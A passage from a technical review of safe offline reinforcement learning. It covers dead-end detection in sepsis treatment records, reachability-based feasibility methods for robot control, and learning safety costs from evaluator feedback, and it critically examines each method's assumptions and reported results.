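The guarantee also assumes exact values, but Fatemi and colleagues prove that it still holds for approximate values if the estimates are correct in every dead-end, never positive, and nowhere higher than the Bellman equation implies. They note that the last condition may fail for neural networks, which tend to overestimate values. Even so, learning what to avoid can be much easier than learning the best policy. Every state that follows a dead-end is another dead-end or death, so the values of dead-ends do not depend on the rest of the state space.

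### The sepsis study

Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the body's own organs. Clinicians treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but both can do harm. Fatemi and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital for 2001 to 2012. Of the 19,611 patients they studied, 1,881 died. The researchers averaged each of 44 measurements over four-hour steps and divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, giving 25 possible combinations per step. A computer can compare all 25, which is impossible with the continuous controls of the robots in the next section.

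A recurrent neural network compressed each patient's history into a state by learning to predict the next measurements. Two other networks estimated $Q_D$ and $Q_R$ for all 25 treatments. Because deaths were rare, each training batch combined 62 ordinary steps with two final steps from patients who died. This made deaths more common in training than in the hospital, so a score of −0.25 does not necessarily mean a 25% risk of death.

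A treatment got a red flag if its $Q_D$ was at or below −0.25 and its $Q_R$ was at or below 0.75. The yellow-flag thresholds were −0.15 and 0.85. To flag a state, the researchers applied the same thresholds to the median score of its 25 treatments, because the highest score was too sensitive to errors. This differs from the definition of a dead-end, where even the best treatment must fail. For example, the robot would get a red flag on the shortcut before deciding whether to brake, because the median of its two scores is about −0.29, even though braking would reduce the risk to 10%.

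The table shows the share of held-out test patients with a red flag at various times before the end of their records.

| Hours before the end | Treatment flagged: died | Treatment flagged: survived | State flagged: died | State flagged: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
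| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Fatemi and colleagues conclude that more than 12% of the treatments given to dying patients 24 hours before death were harmful, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. They also conclude that 2.7% of these patients were in dead-ends up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

A low score means that a patient is likely to die after a treatment. It does not show that the treatment made death harder to avoid, because the other 24 treatments may score just as badly. To show that, one would have to compare the treatment's score with the best available, as in the robot example. At 24 hours, the share of flagged states was almost as high as the share of flagged treatments, so many of the flags probably reflect how ill the patients were.

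The false positive rates also understate how often a flag would be wrong on a ward, because far more patients survived than died. The test set had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If the 24-hour rates applied to all of them, about 34 of the dying patients and 16 of the survivors would have a flagged treatment, so roughly one flag in three would be false. The 2.7% at 48 hours is at most eight patients. The researchers also chose the thresholds from histograms of the test patients' scores, which probably makes the error rates somewhat too low.

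Another difficulty is that DeD treats the last recorded point for patients who died as death, even if biological death came hours or days later. These patients include some whose doctors withdrew life support and some who asked for treatment to stop. In one case that Fatemi and colleagues describe, the family asked for comfort care only and the patient died soon afterwards. If clinicians usually stop treatment in a certain state, patients in that state will nearly always die, and the data cannot show whether further treatment would have saved some of them.

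### Around the first flag

To look for a turning point, Fatemi and colleagues lined up patients by the time of their first red or yellow flag. They kept those with at least 24 hours of data before the flag and 16 hours after, which left 77 survivors and 74 patients who died. Before the flag, the two groups had similar DeD scores and similar scores on SOFA, a standard scale of organ failure. After it, the survivors improved, while the others recovered slightly and then declined sharply. Scores began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag, as doses of fluids and vasopressors rose steeply. The treatments given scored well below the best fifth of the available options.

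The researchers take this as evidence that the groups did not differ from the outset and that better treatments were available. The similar SOFA scores give some support to the first claim. The similar DeD scores give less, because by definition no patient had scores low enough for a flag before the first flag. About half of these patients survived, so a first flag clearly did not mean that a patient had reached a dead-end.

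The evidence that better treatments were available is even weaker. Because the estimates are uncertain, the five best-scoring treatments of the 25 will tend to look better than the one given, even if all 25 are equally good. The rise in doses could have caused the decline, but clinicians also give higher doses to patients who are getting worse. The network that builds the state receives the previous treatment as an input, so a flag may partly reflect the clinicians' own concern about the patient.

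Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate DeD at another hospital, have clinicians review its advice, or test how it performs for different demographic groups. They also note that they trained the networks with a standard algorithm that has no special protection against errors on rarely recorded treatments. They leave the causal relation between treatment and outcome to later work, and warn against denying a patient care based on the flags alone.

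### Planning for the worst outcomes

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) presented DistDeD, a more cautious version of DeD. DeD estimates the average result of a treatment, while DistDeD estimates the full distribution of results and averages only the worst part of it, which gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With 1,000 samples from the distribution and $\alpha=0.35$, the CVaR is the mean of the worst 350. It can never exceed the ordinary mean, so using it in the security rule gives a cap that is at least as strict. DistDeD also adds a training penalty that holds down the scores of treatments missing from the data.

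The study used records from 6,188 patients in MIMIC-IV, 836 of whom died. MIMIC-IV covers the same hospital from 2008 to 2019. The study used one-hour time steps and a state model that could handle irregular measurements. On average, DistDeD raised its first flag 10 hours before DeD did.

Much of this lead could come from a lower bar for raising a flag. A patient's result in the death problem is always either −1 or 0. If the true risk of death is $p$, an exact calculation gives

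$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=-\min\!\big(1,\;p/\alpha\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, this multiplies every risk below 10% by ten and treats all higher risks as certain death. In LifeGate, Killian and colleagues used that $\alpha$ with a threshold of −0.5, and DistDeD raised an alarm three steps earlier than DeD on average. If the estimates had been exact, DistDeD would have flagged any risk above 5%, while DeD, with its threshold of −0.15, would have flagged only risks above 15%. Among the sepsis patients who survived, DistDeD also raised alarms earlier, by a similar margin.

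A better test is how well the scores separate the two groups across all thresholds. This is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It rose from 0.663 for DeD to 0.791 for DistDeD. Adding only the penalty to DeD gave 0.769, and modelling the distribution without the penalty gave 0.774, so either change alone gives most of the gain. Since exact CVaR values would rank patients no better than the mean, the improvement probably comes from more accurate training.

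Separating the groups is still a test of prediction. If clinicians saved a patient who was in great danger, the flag counts as a false positive. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments, and neither sepsis study tests a policy that follows the security rule.

### An exact calculation on a simplified model

For a small enough model, a computer can calculate the lowest achievable risk exactly. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this for ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that groups about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients into 716 clinical states. The best possible policy has a survival rate of 87.5% and the worst 63.3%, so treatment can change survival by at most about 24 percentage points in this model. In DeD's terms, the best policy's value at admission is about −0.125.

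Some deterioration in the model is also unavoidable. Under any policy, at least 44% of patients reach a state in the top quarter for organ failure. A method that treated every such state as a sign of bad care would therefore misclassify many events that no treatment could have prevented. These figures are exact only for the model, whose transition probabilities are estimated from old records. Its creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.

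Gross then trained a neural network policy that matched the best survival rate. The fluid dose from the previous four hours was its most important input in 93.4% of states. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose without responding much to changes in the patient's condition. This strategy could fail outside the model, a problem that the survival rate alone did not reveal.

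### What happens within four hours

Four-hour steps became standard after a 2018 system called the AI Clinician. The usual design takes the patient's state and the treatment from the same four-hour window, so the average blood pressure in that window may already reflect the effect of a drug that is modeled as a response to it. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) avoids this by pairing each state with the treatment in the following window.

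They also compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive care stays. With one of two training methods, policies learned with one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, but with the other, no step length was consistently better. Shorter steps make the order of doses clearer, but a value must then pass through more backups, because 72 hours contain 72 one-hour steps and only 18 four-hour steps.

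*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a simulated trial in which fixed time intervals made learned policies perform worse when deployed, and standard evaluation on recorded data could miss this decline. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) instead lets the length of a step vary, and applies this approach to dosing the blood thinner warfarin.

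### Learning from death alone

DeD learns only from whether a patient died, which is a noisy measure of the quality of care. *medR* (2026) argues that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment, so an agent can learn "superstitious" links between treatments and outcomes. In its experiments, a policy trained on mortality agreed less with the treatments given to survivors than policies trained on other rewards did. This agreement is an imperfect measure of a policy's quality, though, because some patients survive despite poor treatment.

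The noise would average out with enough patients and a complete description of each one's condition, but DeD learned from only 1,509 deaths, spread over many conditions and 25 treatments. Differences in severity can also bias the result. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found that learned policies avoided aggressive treatment because the patients who received it were more likely to die anyway. A more detailed state can reduce this bias, but only for differences the hospital recorded.

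One way to shorten the delay between a dose and its measured effect is to reward improvement during treatment. The MedGym benchmark, introduced in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), bases its sepsis reward on organ failure because organ failure gives more information about a sequence of treatments than the final outcome does. If DeD used such rewards, its scores would no longer be probabilities of death unless the added rewards cancelled out over every run. The designers would also have to decide how much weight to give each organ.

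Limits on vital signs are another way to get a signal at every step. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) requires an oxygen saturation of at least 92% and a urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. It adds a "guardian" that keeps the policy close to recorded patient states. Without the guardian, many of the states the policies reached were outside the data. The guardian also reduced the number of unsafe states when used without the explicit limits.

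### Testing a policy on past patients

Researchers usually judge a new treatment policy by reweighting old records. A patient counts for more if the new policy would probably have chosen the same treatments. The weights multiply at every step, so over a long stay a few patients can dominate the result. The effective sample size measures how many patients contribute meaningfully.

Sun and Tang's test set had about 2,750 stays. The effective sample size was 162 for a policy learned and tested with four-hour steps, and only 48 with one-hour steps. The four-hour policy had an estimated survival rate of 94.9%, with a 95% interval from 92.5% to 96.7%. The clinicians' rate was 94.1%, well inside that interval, so the data do not establish that the learned policy was better. The learned policy also chose treatments quite differently from the clinicians, and old records provide the least evidence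 about policies that do this.

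## Robot-control logs: states that can no longer be kept safe, and logs with almost no violations

A robot can be in a dead-end while still metres from any obstacle. The hospital method uses the lowest achievable risk, but work on robot control often uses the worst constraint violation that the robot will still experience if it acts as safely as possible from now on. This value comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory.

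### The worst moment of the best future

Let $h(s)$ measure how badly state $s$ violates the constraint. It is positive during a violation and zero or negative otherwise. The feasible value of a state is

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}\,h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

The maximum gives the worst moment of a run, and the minimum selects the policy whose worst moment is least severe. The state is feasible, meaning that some policy avoids every violation, if and only if the resulting value is zero or negative.

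Suppose a car approaches a wall at 4 metres per step. Full braking cuts its speed by 1 metre per step before each move, so the car moves 3, 2 and then 1 metres and stops after 6. Let $h$ be the car's distance past the wall, which is negative while the wall is still ahead. If the car starts 4 metres away, full braking gives $h=-4,-1,1,2$. The state's value is the maximum of these, 2, which is positive, so the state is already infeasible. If the car starts 10 metres away, the same braking gives $-10,-7,-5,-4$ and a value of $-4$. A car 4 metres away but moving at only 2 metres per step can stop within 1 metre, so its value is $-3$.

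The value also has a Bellman equation. When the next state $s'$ follows with certainty from the action,

$$Q_h^*(s,a)=\max\Big\{h(s),\;\min_{a'}Q_h^*(s',a')\Big\}.$$

In the first example, the 2 passes back from the end of the run through $\max(1,2)$, $\max(-1,2)$ and $\max(-4,2)$ without shrinking.

A cost critic instead adds up violations. If the cost is $h$ when $h$ is positive and 0 otherwise, the doomed car has a total cost of 3, while braking from 7 metres and braking from 10 metres both have a total cost of 0. Their feasible values differ, at $-1$ and $-4$. This margin is useful because costs cannot be negative, so the lowest total cost from every feasible state is exactly 0, and a neural network cannot reliably distinguish 0 from a small positive number. The feasible value changes sign at the boundary between feasible and infeasible states, but it is the same for one violation as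 for a hundred equally bad ones.

### FISOR: learning the value from recorded actions

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, adapted this value to fixed logs. Their method, FISOR, uses a discounted version of the equation,

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),V_h(s')\},$$

because repeated updates then converge. The result equals the exact value only as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

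The benchmark logs record costs but not distances to a hazard, so Zheng and colleagues set $h=-1$ for steps without cost and $h=25$ for steps with one. A state $k$ steps before an unavoidable violation then has the value $-1+26\gamma^k$. With their discount factor of 0.99, this value is positive only up to 324 steps before the violation, so earlier states look safe even though the violation is unavoidable. With 1 instead of 25, the limit would have been 68 steps. They chose 25 because FISOR worked best when its average predicted value was near zero, but the choice also determines how long a delay the method can handle.

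The same number determines how much risk counts as infeasible. If a violation follows with probability $p$, the fitted value is an average over the possible outcomes, about $26p-1$ ignoring the discount. It is positive when $p$ exceeds 1/26, or about 3.8%. By that standard, every option open to the warehouse robot is infeasible, including the long way, which has a 4% collision rate. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances and probabilistic constraints can be difficult for FISOR.

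Taking the minimum over all next actions would include actions missing from the log, some of which the critic would wrongly score as safe. FISOR therefore fits $V_h$ only to recorded actions, with a lopsided loss known as expectile regression:

$$\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(Q_h>V_h)\big|\,(Q_h-V_h)^2,\qquad \tau=0.9.$$

Being above an action's $Q_h$ costs nine times as much as being below it by the same amount, so $V_h$ settles near the safest recorded actions. How near depends on how common they are. On the shortcut, the robot braked in 20% of runs, with a 10% collision rate, and otherwise collided in 47.5%. The fitted value corresponds to a risk of

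$$\frac{0.2\times0.9\times0.10+0.8\times0.1\times0.475}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}\approx 21.5\%.$$

That is well below the log's average of 40%, but still twice the risk of a robot that always brakes.

FISOR then trains its policy to imitate recorded actions with the weights

$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}\exp(\alpha_1A_r)\,\mathbb{1}(Q_h\le0) & \text{if } V_h\le0,\\ \exp(-\alpha_2A_h) & \text{if } V_h>0,\end{cases}$$

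where $A_r=Q_r-V_r$ and $A_h=Q_h-V_h$ are the advantages for reward and violation, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how strongly they count. In feasible states the policy seeks reward among safe actions. In infeasible states it ignores reward and reduces the violation. The policy is a diffusion model, a network that produces an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It proposes 16 actions, and the agent takes the one with the lowest $Q_h$.

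Unlike CPQ with a strict budget, FISOR can therefore still choose between two unsafe options. On the shortcut, it scores braking at about 1.6 and not braking at about 11.4, so the robot brakes. However, when $h$ takes only two values, FISOR similarly cannot rank actions in a violating state. They all score 25, so the value cannot favour leaving a hazardous area over staying in it.

### How well FISOR works

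Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 DSRL tasks, with cost limits of 10 in Safety Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. It was the only one of seven methods to meet the limit on every task. When they replaced its safety value with a summed cost on the eight Bullet tasks, the average reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03, and the average cost rose from 0.10 to 1.12 times the limit. Removing the separate objective for infeasible states raised the average cost from 0.53 to 4.09 on six tasks with a simulated car.

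Even so, FISOR did not achieve its goal of zero violations. Its score of 0.83 on CarGoal1 means a cost of about 8 per run. Zheng and colleagues explain that the constraint applies only to states like those in the log, and that the policy may reach other states. Its rewards were also negligible on the two Button tasks, at −0.02 and 0.01.

### Monotone Viability Learning

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, presents MoViL, a method that removes the discount. It keeps the cost budget at zero and assumes that a step's cost depends only on the state it leads to, so a set of states can be called safe. Collisions and leaving the road fit this assumption, but a limit on joint torque, like the one in CPQ's original experiments, fits only if the state includes the last action.

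The method starts with $\mathcal{K}_0$, the set of all states that are not violations, and repeatedly shrinks it:

$$\mathcal{K}_{k+1}=\mathcal{K}_k\cap\mathrm{Pre}(\mathcal{K}_k).$$

$\mathrm{Pre}(\mathcal{K})$ contains the states where some action is certain to lead into $\mathcal{K}$. $\mathcal{K}_k$ therefore contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for the next $k$ steps. The car 4 metres from the wall at 4 metres per step is in $\mathcal{K}_0$, and also in $\mathcal{K}_1$, because braking leaves it 1 metre short of the wall. It is not in $\mathcal{K}_2$, because the next move takes it into the wall.

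The sets can only shrink, because a state that leaves never returns. Under mild conditions, they converge to the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. Each intermediate set also has an exact meaning. The main benefit for delayed harm is that the network learns a yes-or-no classification at every stage, so a violation 50 steps away produces as large a training signal as one 2 steps away. In FISOR, by contrast, the value of a state that can no longer be kept safe moves towards the "safe" side as the violation gets further away.

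### Building the sets from a log

At each stage, MoViL gives a recorded step the label 1 if it caused no violation and ended in the previous set, and 0 otherwise. A network learns to predict these labels from the state. Training gives positive labels a weight of 0.995 and negative ones 0.005, so that a few safe continuations still influence the network when many others are unsafe. A calibration step then corrects for this weighting to estimate how often the recorded behaviour continued safely. MoViL keeps a state if the estimate is at least 10%.

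A state kept by mistake can still be removed later, but a state removed by mistake never returns and may cause the states that lead to it to be removed too. MoViL therefore adds "witness protection", which keeps a recorded state in the $k$th set if $k$ safe steps followed it in the log, whatever the network predicts.

By a second theorem, the learned set contains no doomed states and keeps every state with enough recorded safe actions, provided that the network's errors are small and actions have deterministic outcomes. Random outcomes undermine this guarantee, especially when harm is delayed. In the warehouse log, 52.5% of the robots that did not brake on the shortcut finished safely. That is well above 10%, so MoViL would keep the state that follows not braking, and would therefore count not braking as a safe action. The alarm would come one step later, when the robot can no longer brake.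 Adding details such as speed and floor conditions to the state would help by making outcomes more predictable.

When the policy runs, a simple imitation network, trained on the highest-reward fifth of the runs with a total cost of at most 10, proposes an action. Two other networks each estimate the probability that the action leads into the final set, and the robot takes the action if the lower estimate is at least 0.99. Otherwise, the robot takes whichever of that action and nine random variations has the lowest estimated cost. This cost estimate comes from an ordinary summed-cost critic with a discount factor of 0.95, which gives a violation 100 steps away only 0.6% of the weight of an immediate one.

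### How accurate the sets are

The first test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed, can only steer, and must avoid a round obstacle. This problem is small enough that the true viability kernel can be calculated on a grid. The table compares MoViL with FISOR and with FVI, which requires the car's equations of motion.

| Method | Overlap with the true set | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe | Training time |
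|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

MoViL had the best overlap, but FISOR made no measurable dangerous errors. Which is preferable depends on how bad an accident would be compared with losing freedom of movement. MoViL's overlap passed 99% after eight stages, or 0.8 seconds of driving, so almost all the danger lay within that time and the test provides little evidence about long delays.

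MoViL stayed within the cost limit of 10 on all 17 benchmark tasks. Its average cost was 0.04 times the limit on the Bullet tasks and 0.03 times in MetaDrive, with rewards of 0.56 and 0.58. FISOR averaged 0.17 and 0.38 times the limit, with rewards of 0.43 and 0.40. MoViL came close to its objective of zero violations, but its cost was 0.00 on only five tasks. It used at most 100 stages in these tests, so it could not detect doomed states whose violation lay further ahead.

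The comparison leaves out Safety Gymnasium, the suite with the difficult Button tasks. Results for the same method also vary between papers. FISOR's cost per run on the MetaDrive task with easy roads and dense traffic is about 12.6 here, but about 1.3 in the paper by Zheng and colleagues. Part of MoViL's success comes from its choice of runs to imitate, since the imitation network alone stayed just within the average limit on the Bullet tasks. Adding the safety check lowered the cost further but also reduced the reward somewhat.

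FOCAL, introduced the same month in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, keeps FISOR's value function but replaces its diffusion policy with a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder produces an action in one pass, which cuts the time for 1,000 steps from about 18 seconds to 1.43 seconds. FOCAL also samples less varied actions as a state approaches the feasibility boundary. On CarGoal1, this reduced the cost to 0.80 times the limit, compared with 1.36 to 1.63 times the limit for three fixed levels of variation. The paper states that FOCAL cannot guarantee safety in every state because its critic still classifies some unsafe actions as feasible.

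### Logs without accidents

All these methods need examples of violations. A carefully collected log may contain none, because a person takes over whenever the robot is about to hit something. The log then ends in states that are still safe but would have led to a crash without the intervention. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls these states "safe-yet-infeasible". With no violations in the log, $h$ is −1 everywhere, so FISOR learns to classify every state as safe and optimizes only for reward.

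Xue and colleagues showed this on 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks after deleting all unsafe data. FISOR's average cost was 10.7 times the limit of 10, and it exceeded the limit on every task. Plain imitation averaged 4.4 times the limit and also exceeded it on every task.

PROCO, the proposed remedy, adds a written description of the constraint. A large language model turns the description into a short program that labels any state safe or unsafe. The model is instructed to label states close to a violation as unsafe too. PROCO then tests the program on the data. The program must flag every known unsafe example in the test (up to 100, if there are any) and between 10% and 30% of the safe log. If it fails, the language model receives the percentages and tries again, up to ten times.

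In one task, a robot must stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and must not touch pillars. The first program used distances of 0.3 metres for hazards and 0.45 for pillars, and flagged only 2% of the safe data. The second used 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 and 0.6. In a task with a speed limit, the first program included a 5% margin but missed two of the 100 unsafe examples. Speed was recorded at the end of each step, and the robot could exceed the limit during the step. The language model eventually widened the margin to 15%.

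### Imagined unsafe futures

The program can only label states, so PROCO also has to predict where the recorded states could lead. It trains seven networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keeps the five most accurate. Starting from recorded states, it adds noise to the current policy's actions and predicts one step ahead. If any of the five predictions is unsafe, it labels the predicted state unsafe. It keeps only the predicted transitions that contain a violation.

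The value update for imagined steps also assumes the worst of the five predictions:

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\max_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}V_h(s')\Big\},$$

where $\hat T(s,a)$ is the set of predicted next states. Imagined steps train only this safety value. The reward estimates and the policy learn from real data, although the policy uses the safety value to weight that data.

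The cautious labels make such short predictions useful. Suppose a person always takes over when the car from the earlier example is 4 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per step. A collision is two steps away, so a one-step prediction would not show it. But if the program flags everything within 2 metres of the wall, a one-step prediction is enough, because even with full braking the car will be 1 metre from the wall after one step. However, the program also flags a car parked safely 1 metre from the wall.

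Adding PROCO to FISOR reduced the average cost from 10.7 times the limit to 0.60 times, and the combined method met the limit on 15 of the 17 tasks. Xue and colleagues also added PROCO to two other offline methods, which raised the number of safe tasks from two to eight for LSPC and from one to 12 for CAPS. But the reward fell too, from 0.50 to 0.14 for FISOR. It was close to zero on most of the Button and Push tasks that involve a car, so some of the added safety comes from policies that do very little of the task.

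### When the description or the model is wrong

Xue and colleagues changed one part of PROCO at a time, using FISOR as the base method. A cost of 1 is the limit.

| Change to PROCO | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| No instruction to be cautious | 1.51 | 0.17 |
| No testing of the program on data | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| No prediction of future states | 1.27 | 0.19 |
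| Predictions two steps ahead | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Predictions five steps ahead | 4.41 | 0.15 |
| Program written by DeepSeek R1 instead of o4-mini | 0.97 | 0.14 |

Prediction errors clearly matter. With five-step predictions, the average cost was 6.2 times the limit on the 12 navigation tasks, but only about 0.2 times the limit on the five speed-limit tasks. According to Xue and colleagues, movement is harder to predict in the navigation tasks, so errors accumulate over the five steps. PROCO works on the navigation tasks mainly because it looks one step ahead and relies on the cautious labels for the rest.

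The PROCO paper also gives a proof that adding PROCO cannot make a policy less safe by making states look safer, even if its predictions are poor. The proof has a gap because it treats the result of expectile regression as a quantile. Replacing one positive number with another cannot change the sign of a quantile, but it can change the sign of an expectile, which also depends on the size of the numbers. In the experiments, some policies were less safe with PROCO. On the Walker2d task, the cost rose from 0 to 2.08 for LSPC and from 0.39 to 2.83 for CAPS, although three training runs per method leave a lot of room for chance.

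None of the tests used an incorrect description. If the description left out pillars, the 100 unsafe examples might reveal the omission, provided some of them involved pillars. But the language model receives only percentages and a request to be more or less cautious, so it might respond by widening the margin around the other hazards. Without unsafe examples, the only remaining check is the share of safe data flagged, and a program that ignores pillars can easily pass it. Xue and colleagues suggest having people review the program, and add that PROCO cannot be used if the constraint depends on something the robot's observations do not reveal.

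## Giving each step the verdict on its run: learning costs from trajectory feedback

PROCO requires someone to write down the constraint, which is often impossible. Most drivers can recognise an aggressive lane change, but few could define one in distances and speeds. The alternative is to have an evaluator, a person or a monitoring program, judge examples of behaviour, and then to learn the cost from those judgments.

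### Reading a halt as a forecast

An early method of this kind, by Poletti and colleagues, learns from a supervisor's decisions to halt the agent. It uses a formula in which a halt becomes more likely as the supervisor expects more cost ahead, and infers the costs that best explain where the supervisor stopped the agent and where it ran undisturbed. The method assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, and estimates the weights by Bayesian sampling. The agent then subtracts the estimated cost from its reward and trains again.

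Suppose a collision has a cost of 1, and the warehouse robot's supervisor has $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.8$. At step 3, one step before any collision, the chance of a halt is $1-\exp(-0.8\times0.475)$, or about 32%, if the robot did not brake, and about 8% if it did. A halt is therefore evidence that the robot did not brake, even in a run that would have ended safely. But these probabilities depend on what the supervisor expects the robot to do next, so the method has to record which policy was running at each halt.

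Poletti and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent heading for a goal among five fixed hazards. After 100 rounds of feedback, it collected about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback. However, the simulated supervisor followed the same formula that the learner assumed, so the experiment did not test supervisors who behave differently.

### From one verdict to many labels

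Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), introduced in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), cuts a run into segments of equal length and asks an evaluator for a verdict on each. It assumes that every step is either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1. A segment is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The method makes no assumption about how cautious the evaluator is.

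Let $p(s,a)$ be the estimated probability that action $a$ in state $s$ is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its probability of being safe is the product of theirs. With $y=1$ for a safe verdict and $y=0$ for an unsafe one, the natural loss to minimise is

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\sum_t\log p(s_t,a_t)+(1-y)\log\Big(1-\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big].$$

Multiplying the steps' safety probabilities causes problems in long segments. A new network that gives every step a 50% chance of being safe gives a 500-step run a chance of about $10^{-151}$ of being safe. If the verdict is "unsafe", the loss is already almost zero, so the network learns next to nothing from it, even though it hasn't identified which step was unsafe. Chirra and colleagues measured the training signal with verdicts on whole runs and found that it either vanished or exploded.

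They therefore replace $1-\prod_t p$ with $\prod_t(1-p)$:

$$L_{\text{sur}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\sum_t\log p(s_t,a_t)+(1-y)\sum_t\log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The original loss takes an unsafe verdict to mean that at least one step in the segment was unsafe, while the new loss takes it to mean that every step was. Each step is labeled with its segment's verdict, so training becomes ordinary classification with some wrong labels, all of them on safe steps that share a segment with an unsafe one.

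The new loss is never smaller than the original, so making it small also makes the original small. However, the correct answer does not minimise it. A network that was certain, and right, about a safe step in an unsafe segment would have an infinite loss. The best solution is instead

$$p^*=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the numbers of times the step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF gives a step a cost of 1 if $p^*$ is below one half, and a cost of 0 otherwise.

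### The warehouse robot

With one verdict per run, the robot's log gives these results.

| Step | In safe runs | In unsafe runs | Share safe | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the long way | 48 | 2 | 96% | 0 |
| Taking the shortcut | 30 | 20 | 60% | 0 |
| Braking | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0 |
| Not braking | 21 | 19 | 52.5% | 0 |
| Colliding | 0 | 22 | 0% | 1 |

The classifier marks only the collision as unsafe. RLSF therefore identifies the unsafe event, which the run labels did not show, but assigns no cost to the choices at steps 1 and 2. The costs in the bad run are 0, 0, 0, 1, the same as in a log with a cost at every step.

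The cost critic still has to propagate the cost of 1 from the collision back to the choices before it. RLSF trains its critic on fresh runs of the current policy, so the estimates stay up to date as the robot learns to brake. However, delay still causes all the same difficulties for the critic.

Not braking only narrowly avoids a cost. If two more of the 40 unbraked runs had ended in a collision, only 47.5% of them would have been safe, and every failure to brake would have received a cost of 1, even in runs that ended well. The expected cost of not braking would have jumped from about 0.5 to at least 1.5. For delayed harm, this mistake might even be useful, since it penalises the decision two steps before the crash. But the penalty's size has little to do with the size of the risk, and it depends on how the robot happened to behave in the labelled runs.

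### A guarantee that favours caution

Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost can overestimate the true cost but never underestimate it. An unsafe step always gets a cost of 1 because it never appears in a safe segment, while a safe step gets a cost of 1 by mistake if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. A policy that keeps the learned cost within the budget therefore also keeps the true cost within it.

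The proof assumes that the classifier reaches the best solution and that every state and action appears in the feedback. No finite set of runs can meet the second condition when states are continuous. The proof also assumes that the evaluator follows the labelling rule. The cut-off at one half tolerates some labelling errors, because an unsafe step keeps its cost as long as most of the segments containing it are labelled "unsafe".

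RLSF also has to know the budget in advance. Low and colleagues, whose own method doesn't need to, add that RLSF assumes a known number of constraints. A budget of 40 is meant to allow 40 unsafe steps, but it allows fewer if the classifier also counts many safe steps as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues tried raising the budget by a constant to compensate. This increased the reward on a task with a simulated car, but the guarantee holds only if the constant is no larger than the error, which nobody knows beforehand.

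### How long a segment can be

Suppose 1% of steps are unsafe and that they occur independently. A safe step in a ten-step segment then has about a 9% chance of being wrongly labeled unsafe. The chance reaches 50% in a 70-step segment, and in longer ones the classifier would mark most safe steps as unsafe. Real violations tend to cluster. For example, a robot that leaves its permitted area usually stays outside for a while. Clustering leaves more segments free of violations, so fewer safe steps are mislabeled.

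Shorter segments give cleaner labels, but each verdict covers fewer earlier decisions. If the evaluator judged the robot's run in two halves, steps 1 and 2 would always be labeled safe, whatever happened at step 4. The critic alone would then have to link not braking to the collision.

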